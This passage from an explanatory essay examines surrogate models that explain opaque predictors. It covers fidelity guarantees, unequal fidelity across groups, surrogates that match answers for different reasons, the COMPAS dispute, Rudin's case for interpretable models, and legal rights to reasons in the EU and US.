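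Koriche and colleagues extend this idea to formulas. They define the relevance error as how often the predictor gives a different answer on nearby cases for which the formula gives the same total as for the original. They prove that this error is at most the surrogate's average error over the neighbourhood divided by (1 − p)ᵏ, where k is the number of attributes in the formula and p is the chance that a sample changes any given attribute. For five attributes, the bound is 4.8 times the average error when p is 27%, but only 1.3 times when p is 5%. High fidelity in a narrow neighbourhood therefore limits how often the same reason can lead to a different answer, but only within that neighbourhood.

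Cases close to the decision boundary are the hardest to generalise from. In one example from *Anchors*, a program gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, race, marital status and occupation, so it would apply to very few other people.

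## If the surrogate gives the same answers, does it give the same reasons?

With a few hundred queries, an analyst can get a mathematical guarantee that a surrogate agrees with its predictor. But the guarantee covers only their answers, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

### What a fidelity score guarantees

The 92% fidelity of the bank's tree was its rate of agreement on 100 particular loans. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, also define fidelity as the probability that the two models agree on an input x drawn at random from a distribution D, which specifies how likely each input is:

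fidelity(g) = P(g(x) = h(x)), with x drawn from D.

Here h is the predictor and g is the surrogate. The bank needs to know this probability because it will use the tree on applications that the analyst hasn't tried, but the analyst can only estimate it from a sample.

Suppose the learning program picks a tree from a finite set H of candidates, and the tree agrees with the network on all m random queries. It may just have been lucky. A tree whose fidelity is below 1 − ε has a chance of less than (1 − ε)ᵐ of agreeing on every query, and this is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such tree in H passes is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of candidates. To keep this chance down to δ, the analyst needs

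m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million candidate trees and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 20 × (13.8 + 3.0), or about 337 queries. The chance that any candidate tree with less than 95% fidelity matches the network on all 337 is at most 5%.

The number of queries needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, and a billion trees would need only 475. If the analyst had chosen a single tree before seeing any answers, 60 queries would have been enough. The other 277 are needed because the program chooses the tree that best fits the answers.

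A small tree rarely agrees with a network on every query. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard bound on prediction errors that also works for disagreements. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate of disagreement exceeds the observed rate by no more than

√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For a million trees and 337 queries, this margin is 16 percentage points. A tree that disagrees with the network on 5% of the queries therefore has a guaranteed fidelity of only 79%. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes 3,363 queries.

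Both guarantees apply only to inputs drawn from D. If the bank starts lending to students, or if the analyst drew the queries from made-up applications, the tree could do much worse on the applications the bank receives.

### Who gets the errors

Fidelity is an average, so it doesn't show whether the surrogate is likely to match the predictor in a particular case. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, address this by giving each leaf of an extracted tree its own fidelity estimate, with a range. They hold back a third of the training data to correct the tree's estimates, which would otherwise be overconfident. In one example, the tree imitates a network that predicts whether a molecule will block an enzyme involved in human metabolism. A chemist can see which leaves match the network closely and which are unreliable.

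A surrogate may also match the model less closely for some groups of people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on four sets of records and measured how well LIME and small decision trees matched the networks' predictions for different groups. The table gives the results in percentage points of fidelity.

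| Prediction (groups compared) | LIME: worst group's shortfall from average | LIME: mean gap between groups | Tree: worst group's shortfall from average | Tree: mean gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam (five racial groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending (two racial groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

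LIME's average fidelity was above 85%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the large gaps in the first two rows. The gaps were mostly smaller when the predictor was a logistic regression, which is closer in form to LIME's formulas. Restricting LIME to fewer attributes makes its explanations easier to read but tended to widen the gaps.

The group with the worst explanations was sometimes the majority. On the income data, explanations for one sex were 20.6 points worse than for the other but only 6.9 points worse than average, so that sex must have made up about two-thirds of the people.

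These gaps matter to anyone who uses a surrogate to check whether a predictor treats groups equally. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 45% of women, while its surrogate approves 60% of men and 55% of women. The surrogate shows a difference of 5 points, but the network's is 15. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the size of this misstatement equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Within each group, wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel out, so only the excess of one over the other counts.

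Balagopalan and colleagues tried several ways to close the gaps:

- They fitted LIME's formulas twice, giving extra weight the second time to the cases that the first fit got wrong. This reduced the gaps on three of the four data sets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases.
- They gave the tree-learning program equal numbers of examples from each group. This made little difference on most data sets, and in one case it widened the gap substantially.
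- They retrained the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more alike. The mean gap for trees fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but on a measure of how well the tree ranks students, it rose from 5.8 to 7.0.
- They trained a new intensive-care network on ten attributes that carried almost no information about sex. The gaps fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, although the ranking measure still showed gaps of up to 6.6 points for trees.

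Some of this improvement comes from making the predictor worse. When Balagopalan and colleagues made the bar-exam network's predicted pass rates nearly equal across groups, the network predicted that over 99% of students would pass. A surrogate can easily match a network that nearly always gives the same answer.

### Same answers, different reasons

Closing these gaps would not show that the surrogate and the predictor use the same information. Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone with less than £5,000 in savings and approves everyone else, while the tree refuses everyone who rents and approves everyone who owns their home. Suppose also that 95% of applicants either rent and have less than £5,000 or own their home and have at least £5,000. The tree then has 95% fidelity, although it ignores savings and the network ignores housing. A larger sample of applications would only give a more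 precise estimate of the 95%.

The analyst can expose the difference by changing only the answer about housing in each application. The tree's decision flips every time, while the network's never does, so the two models disagree on the 95 applications where they used to agree and agree on the other 5.

| What the analyst changes | Tree's decision | Network's decision | Fidelity on the edited applications |
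|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays the same | Stays the same | 95% |
| Housing only | Flips | Stays the same | 5% |
| Savings only | Stays the same | Flips | 5% |
| Both | Flips | Flips | 95% |

A tree that split on savings would have matched the network perfectly, so a good learning program would have found it if the data included savings. But people who study a predictor from outside often have only some of its inputs, and sometimes they have inputs it doesn't use. A surrogate with high fidelity can therefore hide what the predictor relies on. The same problem occurs with language models. A simplified transformer can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new data, and two models can give the same answers from different causes.

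### The dispute over COMPAS

A well-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the calculation secret. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores come from 137 questions, and race is not one of them.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 of them. The regression estimates the probability that COMPAS scored someone medium or high rather than low, based on race, age group, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years.

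The weight for being Black was 0.477, which was statistically significant. For a man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and does not reoffend within two years, the regression gives an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 26% if he is Black. The second figure is 45% higher, and ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

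Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* calls the regression models misspecified and the conclusion of racial bias false. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends the regression as a test for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other factors. The test found a relationship that those factors could not explain.

Rudin treats the regression as a surrogate for COMPAS and accuses ProPublica of assuming that both rely on the same attributes. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS calculated from the other two, much as the bank's tree used housing in place of savings. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

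Rudin, Wang and Coker tested this in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) by trying to reconstruct part of COMPAS. Its documentation describes the score as a weighted sum in which each year of age counts the same. If so, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. Instead, they fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from everyone's score and trained four kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race. They did the same for COMPAS's separate score for violent crime. Leaving out race raised the typical error by only 1.6% to 3.1%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

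This reconstruction also has weaknesses. The models that used race did slightly better in all eight comparisons. Rudin and colleagues lacked the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. If COMPAS gives a lot of weight to questions such as how hard it is to find a well-paid job, it could disadvantage Black defendants without using race. Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the published version puts defendants into three age groups. The regression is therefore more flexible than a straight line, though it still treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. Black defendants in these data tended to be younger, so its weight for race may include some of the effect of age.

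Rudin's main criticism is still sound, because an accurate model that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS does. Leaving race out of an accurate model also doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race or attributes that stand in for it. The criticism doesn't refute ProPublica's claim that Black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants with similar records, although a finer adjustment for age might shrink the difference. ProPublica's other main finding, which doesn't depend on a surrogate, is that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received medium or high scores, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

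### Why equally good surrogates conflict

Different models can predict about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) credits the idea to Leo Breiman and defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error found.

Formulas that give the same answers can give very different explanations. Suppose two attributes, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the available data, and the predictor's score is 2x₁. The formulas 2x₁, 2x₂, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ all reproduce the scores exactly, but x₂ has no effect in the first, the whole effect in the second, half of it in the third and a negative effect in the fourth. If the attributes are only nearly equal, the formulas differ slightly in fidelity, and a small change in the sample or in the limit on complexity can change which one the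 learning program picks.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures how much each of the good models relies on an attribute, instead of trusting one model. It swaps the attribute's values between people and divides the model's new error by its old one. It also offers a stricter measure that swaps values only between people who are alike in their other attributes.

The two measures give different results for the bank's tree. If half the applicants rent, swapping the housing answers among all applicants raises the tree's disagreement with the network from 5% to 50%, a ratio of 10. Swapping them only among applicants on the same side of the £5,000 savings threshold leaves the disagreement at 5%, a ratio of 1. The tree relies heavily on housing, but housing carries no information about the network's decisions that savings doesn't already provide. The stricter measure requires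 data on savings.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) applies similar thinking to ProPublica's analysis in a thought experiment. Someone who examined all the good models might find that race matters only in those where age and criminal history matter little. That finding would be more complete than the weight for race in any single model.

Engineers have the same problem when they use fast surrogates in place of slow simulations. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate surrogates can give conflicting physical explanations of the same system. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), however, the surrogates that agreed more in their predictions also agreed more about which inputs mattered. The paper argues that when several different kinds of surrogate agree on both, they are very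 unlikely to share an artefact. That argument is weaker if they all lack the same information. For example, surrogates trained without data on savings would all have to use housing or some other substitute, so their agreement would not show that the network uses that substitute.

### Judging an explanation by a stated set of queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that before researchers judge an explanation, they state which queries it has to answer. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

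The proposal treats every explanation as a surrogate and requires three choices. The researcher specifies a distribution of queries μ, a class of allowed explanations and a measure D of how far two answers differ. The best explanation e is the one that minimises

L(e) = the average of D(predictor's answer to q, e's answer to q), with q drawn from μ.

Ordinary fidelity is the special case where every query is an unaltered input and D counts disagreements. A query can also be an intervention, such as changing one attribute of an application or fixing the value of a unit inside the network.

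This fixes the problem in the savings and housing example. Suppose half the queries are ordinary applications, a quarter have only the housing answer changed, and a quarter have only savings moved across the £5,000 threshold. The tree that uses housing now agrees with the network on 0.5 × 95% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.25 × 5% = 50% of queries, no better than a coin toss, while a tree that uses savings agrees on all of them.

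Interventions can also distinguish between explanations that predict the output equally well on ordinary inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network with one binary input. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation includes only A, another only B, and a third both. All three give the right output for every input. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

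Now suppose the researcher sets the input to 0 but forces A to be 1. The network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B gives 0, so it is ruled out. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A in the same way, leaving the one that includes both. If the researcher couldn't intervene, they should report that either unit is sufficient and that the evidence doesn't favour any of the three explanations.

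ProPublica's regression shows how COMPAS scores varied among defendants as they appear in the records. To find out what COMPAS relies on, researchers would have to change one answer on the questionnaire, keep the rest fixed and see whether the score changed, which they can't do with a table of past scores.

Under the proposal, researchers choose the queries and could pick ones that favour a particular explanation. They only have to report their choice so that readers can judge it. In a large network, some units may take over from others only in certain contexts, so nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the explanations. Edited inputs can also be unrealistic, like the impossible telephone lines that lowered the fidelity of Craven's trees. A surrogate might then score lower for failing to match behaviour that never matters in practice.

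Even with well-chosen queries, a good score needs to be compared with a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests whether simple classifiers can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using the internal activity of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than chance with every layer of the trained model. But their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about reviews.

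## If a simple model can stand in, why keep the opaque one?

A bank that has extracted a good tree from its network could switch the network off and let the tree decide, as engineers sometimes do with neural controllers. Rudin uses this possibility to argue against surrogates for decisions with serious consequences, such as those about bail or medical treatment. The argument has four steps:

1. If a surrogate matches the predictor perfectly, people can use the surrogate alone and no longer need the predictor.
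2. If the match is imperfect, the surrogate is sometimes wrong about the predictor. People who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust either model.
3. Anyone who keeps both has to check two models for faults instead of one.
4. For decisions of this kind, a careful analyst can usually build an inherently interpretable model that predicts about as well as the opaque one.

Rudin concludes that people should use the interpretable model from the start. The first two steps of the argument form a dilemma, and the third adds a drawback, but only the fourth shows that a better option exists. Without it, a hospital might have to choose between imperfect explanations and worse diagnoses.

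### Is an imperfect surrogate useless?

The first step is sound for a global surrogate that people can read, but not for a local surrogate. If a formula matches the network exactly only for applicants close to one person, the bank can't use it for other applicants and still needs the network to make the next formula. A perfect copy may also be too large to read as a whole, like some of the exact copies of random forests. But Rudin points out that a large logical model can still provide a short explanation for each person, because an applicant needs only the path through the tree that led to the refusal.

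Rudin imagines a surrogate that agrees with the predictor 90% of the time. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust them, and so nobody can trust the predictor.

But a bank that runs both models can see where they disagree. In the earlier example, the tree and the network gave the same answer on 92 of 100 loans. The bank could use the tree's explanation for those 92 and find another way to explain the other 8. Because the bank knows which 8 these are, the tree's errors needn't mislead anyone, though it would be unfair if most of the 8 came from one group. An applicant or regulator who has only the tree can't make this comparison.

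A surrogate that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is harder to catch, like the tree that used housing when the network used savings. The bank can test the tree's reason by editing the application and running the network again, but a single edit may not be enough. An applicant with two problems, each serious enough for a refusal, would still be refused after fixing one of them, so the bank should also try changing several details together. The bank then uses the tree only to find possible reasons, and checks them against the network's own answers.

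An unreliable surrogate is also no evidence that the predictor is inaccurate. The bank can measure the network's accuracy against repayment records without explaining its predictions. But it can't learn from such a surrogate whether the network relies on something it shouldn't, or on something that may stop predicting repayment next year.

Using a surrogate means checking two models. When an extracted tree contains a strange rule, someone has to find out whether it came from the network or from the extraction. But the surrogate can also expose faults in the network. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, a word that indicates the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have revealed this, and so would an explanation of the opaque one. That concession supports using a surrogate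 when the alternative is an unexplained network.

### How large is the accuracy gap?

Whether an interpretable model can predict as well as an opaque one depends on the type of data. Rudin's claim is mainly about tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as income or number of previous arrests. Rudin writes that neural networks and random forests often do no better on such data than much simpler models, once analysts have prepared the data well.

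One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if at least one of these descriptions fits:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- a person with more than three prior offences

On the Broward County data, these three rules produce false alarms and missed arrests about as often as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning. But Rudin also cites work in which standard machine-learning methods did about as well as interpretable ones at predicting many types of crime.

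The shorter model also leaves less room for typing errors, which Rudin notes seem to be common in COMPAS questionnaires. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of those with three entries.

The program that found the three rules, CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

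CORELS trades accuracy against simplicity, as an analyst does when choosing a surrogate, but it measures errors against the truth instead of a predictor's answers. With λ set to 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. It found the best possible rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Older programs such as C4.5 choose one question at a time and never revise earlier choices, so Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. Poor tree-learning programs may therefore explain some of the advantage that networks had over trees in older experiments.

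Interpretability increases accuracy in projects like Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But being able to read the models helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

These examples come largely from Rudin's own fields, and they don't show that the gap is always small. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, networks were 3 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than C4.5's trees, though Craven had picked tasks that suited networks. Even a small gap can matter. If the bank replaced its network, which is correct for 90% of borrowers, with its tree, which is correct for 88%, it would make 200 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 borrowers.

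For images and text, the gap is much wider. A single pixel means almost nothing, so no short list of rules about pixels can recognise a dog. Rudin and Carlson accepted in 2019 that deep learning was the leading technique for computer vision, although they thought it had no advantage on most other problems. Text has since become another clear exception, because no decision tree that a person could read comes close to a language model at translating a page or answering an open question. For images, Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the network itself, for example by having it compare a new image with known cases. That may make the network easier to explain, but it is still a large network.

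Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. One would forbid organisations to use an opaque model when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the weaker rule would settle many arguments, because it would replace general claims about the accuracy gap between opaque and interpretable models with a measurement for each case.

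### When the network is only a teacher

The simple model may be accurate only because it learned from the opaque one, which is a good reason to train the opaque model but not to keep it afterwards. TREPAN's trees, for instance, learned from neural networks and were 1 to 11 points more accurate than the trees that C4.5 learned directly from the same data.

Zhou (2004) argues in *Rule Extraction* that researchers had been confusing two activities. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate and readable model, with the network as a tool for getting one. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand how a particular network works. Researchers at the time usually judged extracted rules by their fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency (whether rules from different training sessions classify cases in the same way). Zhou would drop fidelity for the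 first activity and accuracy for the second.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network makes a mistake, because the rules can't match both its answer and the true one. Zhou ran into this with an extraction program that produced high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and the reverse in another. Which configuration was better depended on what the rules were for.

The network is right about 90 of the bank's 100 loans. The tree gets 5 of those 90 wrong but avoids 3 of the network's 10 mistakes, so it is right about 88.

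| Change to the tree | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Correct the 5 loans that only the tree gets wrong | 97% | 93% |
| Correct those 5 and copy the network's other 3 mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Correct those 5 and the 7 shared mistakes | 90% | 100% |

Correcting the first 5 loans improves both fidelity and accuracy, which conflict only on the loans that the network gets wrong. The two percentages can therefore never differ by more than the network's error rate, which is 10 points here. Zhou's distinction makes little difference to the scores when the network is very accurate. It matters most when the network is mediocre, because an analyst who wants to understand the network must reproduce many answers that an analyst who wants good rules should ignore.

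A tree trained without access to the network can also agree with it often. If one model is right about 90% of loans and another about 88%, they must agree on at least 78%, and they will agree on more if they tend to fail on the same difficult cases. An analyst who reports a tree's fidelity should therefore compare it with the fidelity of a tree of the same size trained only on the repayment records. If the two are about equal, querying the network did not improve fidelity, and the bank has an ordinary interpretable model it could use instead.

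### When the opaque model belongs to someone else

Rudin is advising people who can choose which model to use. A refused applicant, a journalist or a regulator usually can't replace the lender's model and may not be able to see inside it, so a surrogate may be the only explanation available to them. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS seems to be a black box only because it is secret, since its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it.

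In 2018 Sarah Tan and colleagues proposed auditing opaque models with a method called distill-and-compare. The auditor trains two readable models of the same kind on the same attributes, one to imitate the opaque model's scores and the other to predict the actual outcomes. Where the two differ, the scores may depend on an attribute in a way the outcomes don't justify.

Suppose an auditor has a lender's risk scores for several thousand borrowers and knows who repaid. The auditor fits one model to the scores and another to the repayment outcomes. The first adds 12 points of risk for less than a year in the job, while the second adds only 4, which suggests that the lender penalises new employees too heavily. The first model alone would show only that short employment goes with high scores, which might be reasonable.

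The comparison also makes some errors less serious. If both models are too simple to capture how risk changes with age, for instance, the same distortion may appear in both and partly cancel out. But if the lender uses information the auditor lacks, the first model may assign its effect to another attribute, the problem Rudin saw in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The auditor also knows outcomes only for people who received loans, so the second model may be wrong about the kind of applicant the lender refuses.

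Rudin proposes countering secrecy by changing companies' incentives. Companies that charge for each prediction would lose income if three public rules worked as well, so they have little reason to look for such rules. Banning opaque models where an equally good interpretable one exists would remove the financial advantage of secrecy, though Rudin acknowledges that too broad a ban could drive companies out of useful work. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public. Until the incentives change, outsiders will need surrogates to explain secret models.

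### Training a network that a tree can imitate

A middle course is to keep the network but train it so that small trees can imitate it. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty to the usual training objective:

(prediction error) + λ × (average path length).

The average path length is the average number of tests a case goes through in a decision tree fitted to the network's answers. A network gets a high penalty if it takes a complicated tree to imitate it.

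Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so the program has to calculate how each step would change the penalty. It can't do this directly because the tree changes in jumps. Wu and colleagues therefore train small additional networks to estimate the path length from the main network's weights, and the program uses these smoother estimates instead.

An earlier version of the method used one tree for all cases, which tended to make the network either too simple to be accurate or too complicated to read. Wu and colleagues instead divide the cases into regions that make sense to experts and give each region its own tree. For intensive care, they divide patients by severity of illness or by type of unit. The penalty applies only to the few regions with the longest paths. If it added up the path lengths across all regions, the program could reduce it by making the network's answers trivial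 in the easy regions and leaving the others complicated.

They first tried this on artificial data with 250 training examples, some of them deliberately mislabelled.

| Penalty during training | Accuracy on new cases | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| On one tree for all cases | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| On the most complicated regional trees | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional penalty made the network easier to imitate and more accurate, because the network without a penalty had fitted the mislabelled examples. This supports Rudin's view that simplicity need not reduce accuracy, at least when data are scarce and unreliable.

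On six real datasets, the regional trees agreed with their networks on 87.6% to 91.0% of cases, or 89% on average. Wu and colleagues want agreement to stay below 100%, so that the network follows the trees in most cases but uses its greater flexibility on the difficult ones.

The method lets the analyst trade one half of Rudin's dilemma against the other, but it doesn't escape the dilemma. With a very strong penalty, the networks performed about the same as ordinary regional decision trees, so there was no reason to keep the networks. With a weaker penalty, the trees disagreed with the networks in about one case in nine, close to Rudin's example of 90% agreement. If the disagreements fall on the difficult cases, as Wu and colleagues intend, doctors lack a correct explanation for some of the patients for whom they most need one.

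Two clinicians looked at the trees. An intensive-care specialist confirmed that a patient's mental state was a key factor in predicting ventilation, and asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the tree. For high-risk patients, an HIV specialist preferred the tree from the network to one trained only on those patients' data, because it captured more of the genetic information relevant to drug resistance. One person's choice between two trees is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a tree can learn things from a network that it couldn't learn from a small sample.

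### The legal duty to give reasons

Lenders in the European Union and the United States are not entirely free to choose an opaque model, because the law gives people a right to reasons. When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, required the explanation of an automated decision to be accurate or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

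A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy. The agency told the customer that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and provided a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court saw clear signs that the agency's explanation and score did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

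The Court of Justice ruled that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer differed from its actual assessment, it must also explain how it reached the actual one. A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

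The judgment does not discuss surrogate models, but the words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on one that nobody has checked. A tree that reaches the network's answers in a different way describes a procedure that the lender did not apply. But the ban on bare formulas means a lender with an opaque model has to simplify somehow. The Court suggests that it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by editing the application and querying the network directly, with or without a surrogate to suggest edits. Rudin doubts that such statements are generally enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person.

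The Court interprets EU law but left the Austrian court to decide the dispute. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty bars lenders from using an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In a note on surrogates and similar methods, the bureau added that such explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

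The circular quotes the official interpretations of Regulation B, which implements the Act. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The tree that used housing in place of savings would fail this test despite its 95% fidelity, because a refusal letter based on it would name a factor the network never used and omit the one that mattered. In one respect, though, the American duty is lighter than the European one, because a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

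The circular is no longer in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists it among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 follow-up on the forms lenders use to give reasons. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the Act or Regulation B, but the agency has since changed Regulation B, and two organisations sued over the changes in October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents them, lists three contested changes, which concern discouraging people from applying, special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and lending practices with discriminatory effects. The duty to give reasons is not among them, so it appears to stand, but without the agency's warning about approximate explanations.

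Some states are adding their own requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan and let them correct mistakes. This data can reveal a wrong income or someone else's debt, but it doesn't tell the applicant which item led to the refusal.

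## Do people reason better with a symbolic explanation?

Laws that require lenders to give reasons help people only if they can understand and act on the reasons. In the 1980s, Donald Michie proposed testing understanding directly by teaching people what a machine has learned and measuring whether they perform better.

Michie was interested in programs that perform perfectly but teach people nothing. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino give the example of the chess ending in which a king and queen face a king and rook. One kind of program looks up each position in a table of about four million entries. It needs almost no calculation, but nobody could memorise the table, and each entry gives a move without a reason. Another kind stores little more than the rules of chess and searches through the possible continuations, which takes far more calculation than a person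 can manage. Programs between these extremes use rules that sort positions into types and give each type a move or an intermediate goal. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1982) used the term "human window" for the range that fits the brain's limits on memory and calculation.

A surrogate can fall outside this window on either side. The exact copy of a random forest with 890 leaves is too large to remember. The three formulas cloned from Zalar's pole balancing are short, but they take too much arithmetic to use in real time.

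### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, summarise three criteria that Michie set out in 1988:

- A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form.
- An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then perform better than people who studied the training data alone.

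The last comparison is demanding because people also learn from examples. If a trainee loan officer improves after studying the bank's tree, but another trainee improves just as much by reading old loan files, the tree has failed the test. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, express the comparison as a difference:

explanatory effect = (mean score of people who got the explanation) − (mean score of people who had only the examples).

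They call an explanation beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

Michie assumed that the machine would communicate in symbols, but Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues point out in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) that it can make its predictions using any internal representation, as long as it can communicate its reasons in a form within the human window. A neural network could therefore pass the test with the help of a surrogate.

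Passing wouldn't show that the surrogate is faithful to the network. A tree that corrects some of the network's mistakes, as clones corrected some of their pilots' mistakes, could teach trainees more about borrowers but less about the network. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recommends Michie's criterion for judging machines that do science, but separately requires their explanations to be faithful to the reasoning behind the result. It also matters how well people can predict the network's output after studying the surrogate.

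### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues were the first to show experimentally that a system met the ultra-strong criterion. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a fact about chemistry and replaced the relatives' names with two-letter symbols. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, found the correct rules. Of 22 students who saw the same examples, 13 tried to write down the rules and only one succeeded.

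The other 21 students then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of the concept. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. A separate group of 21 students, who got the rules without first having to look for them, averaged 4.33. This group is the fairer comparison because it hadn't already practised on one test. It scored 2.57 points higher than the unaided students, a large effect of about 1.15 standard deviations.

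Some of that lead may reflect willingness to answer. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing on those would have earned 2.5 points on average, more than the unaided students got. All the students also had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the language the rules were written in, so the result may not hold for loan applicants.

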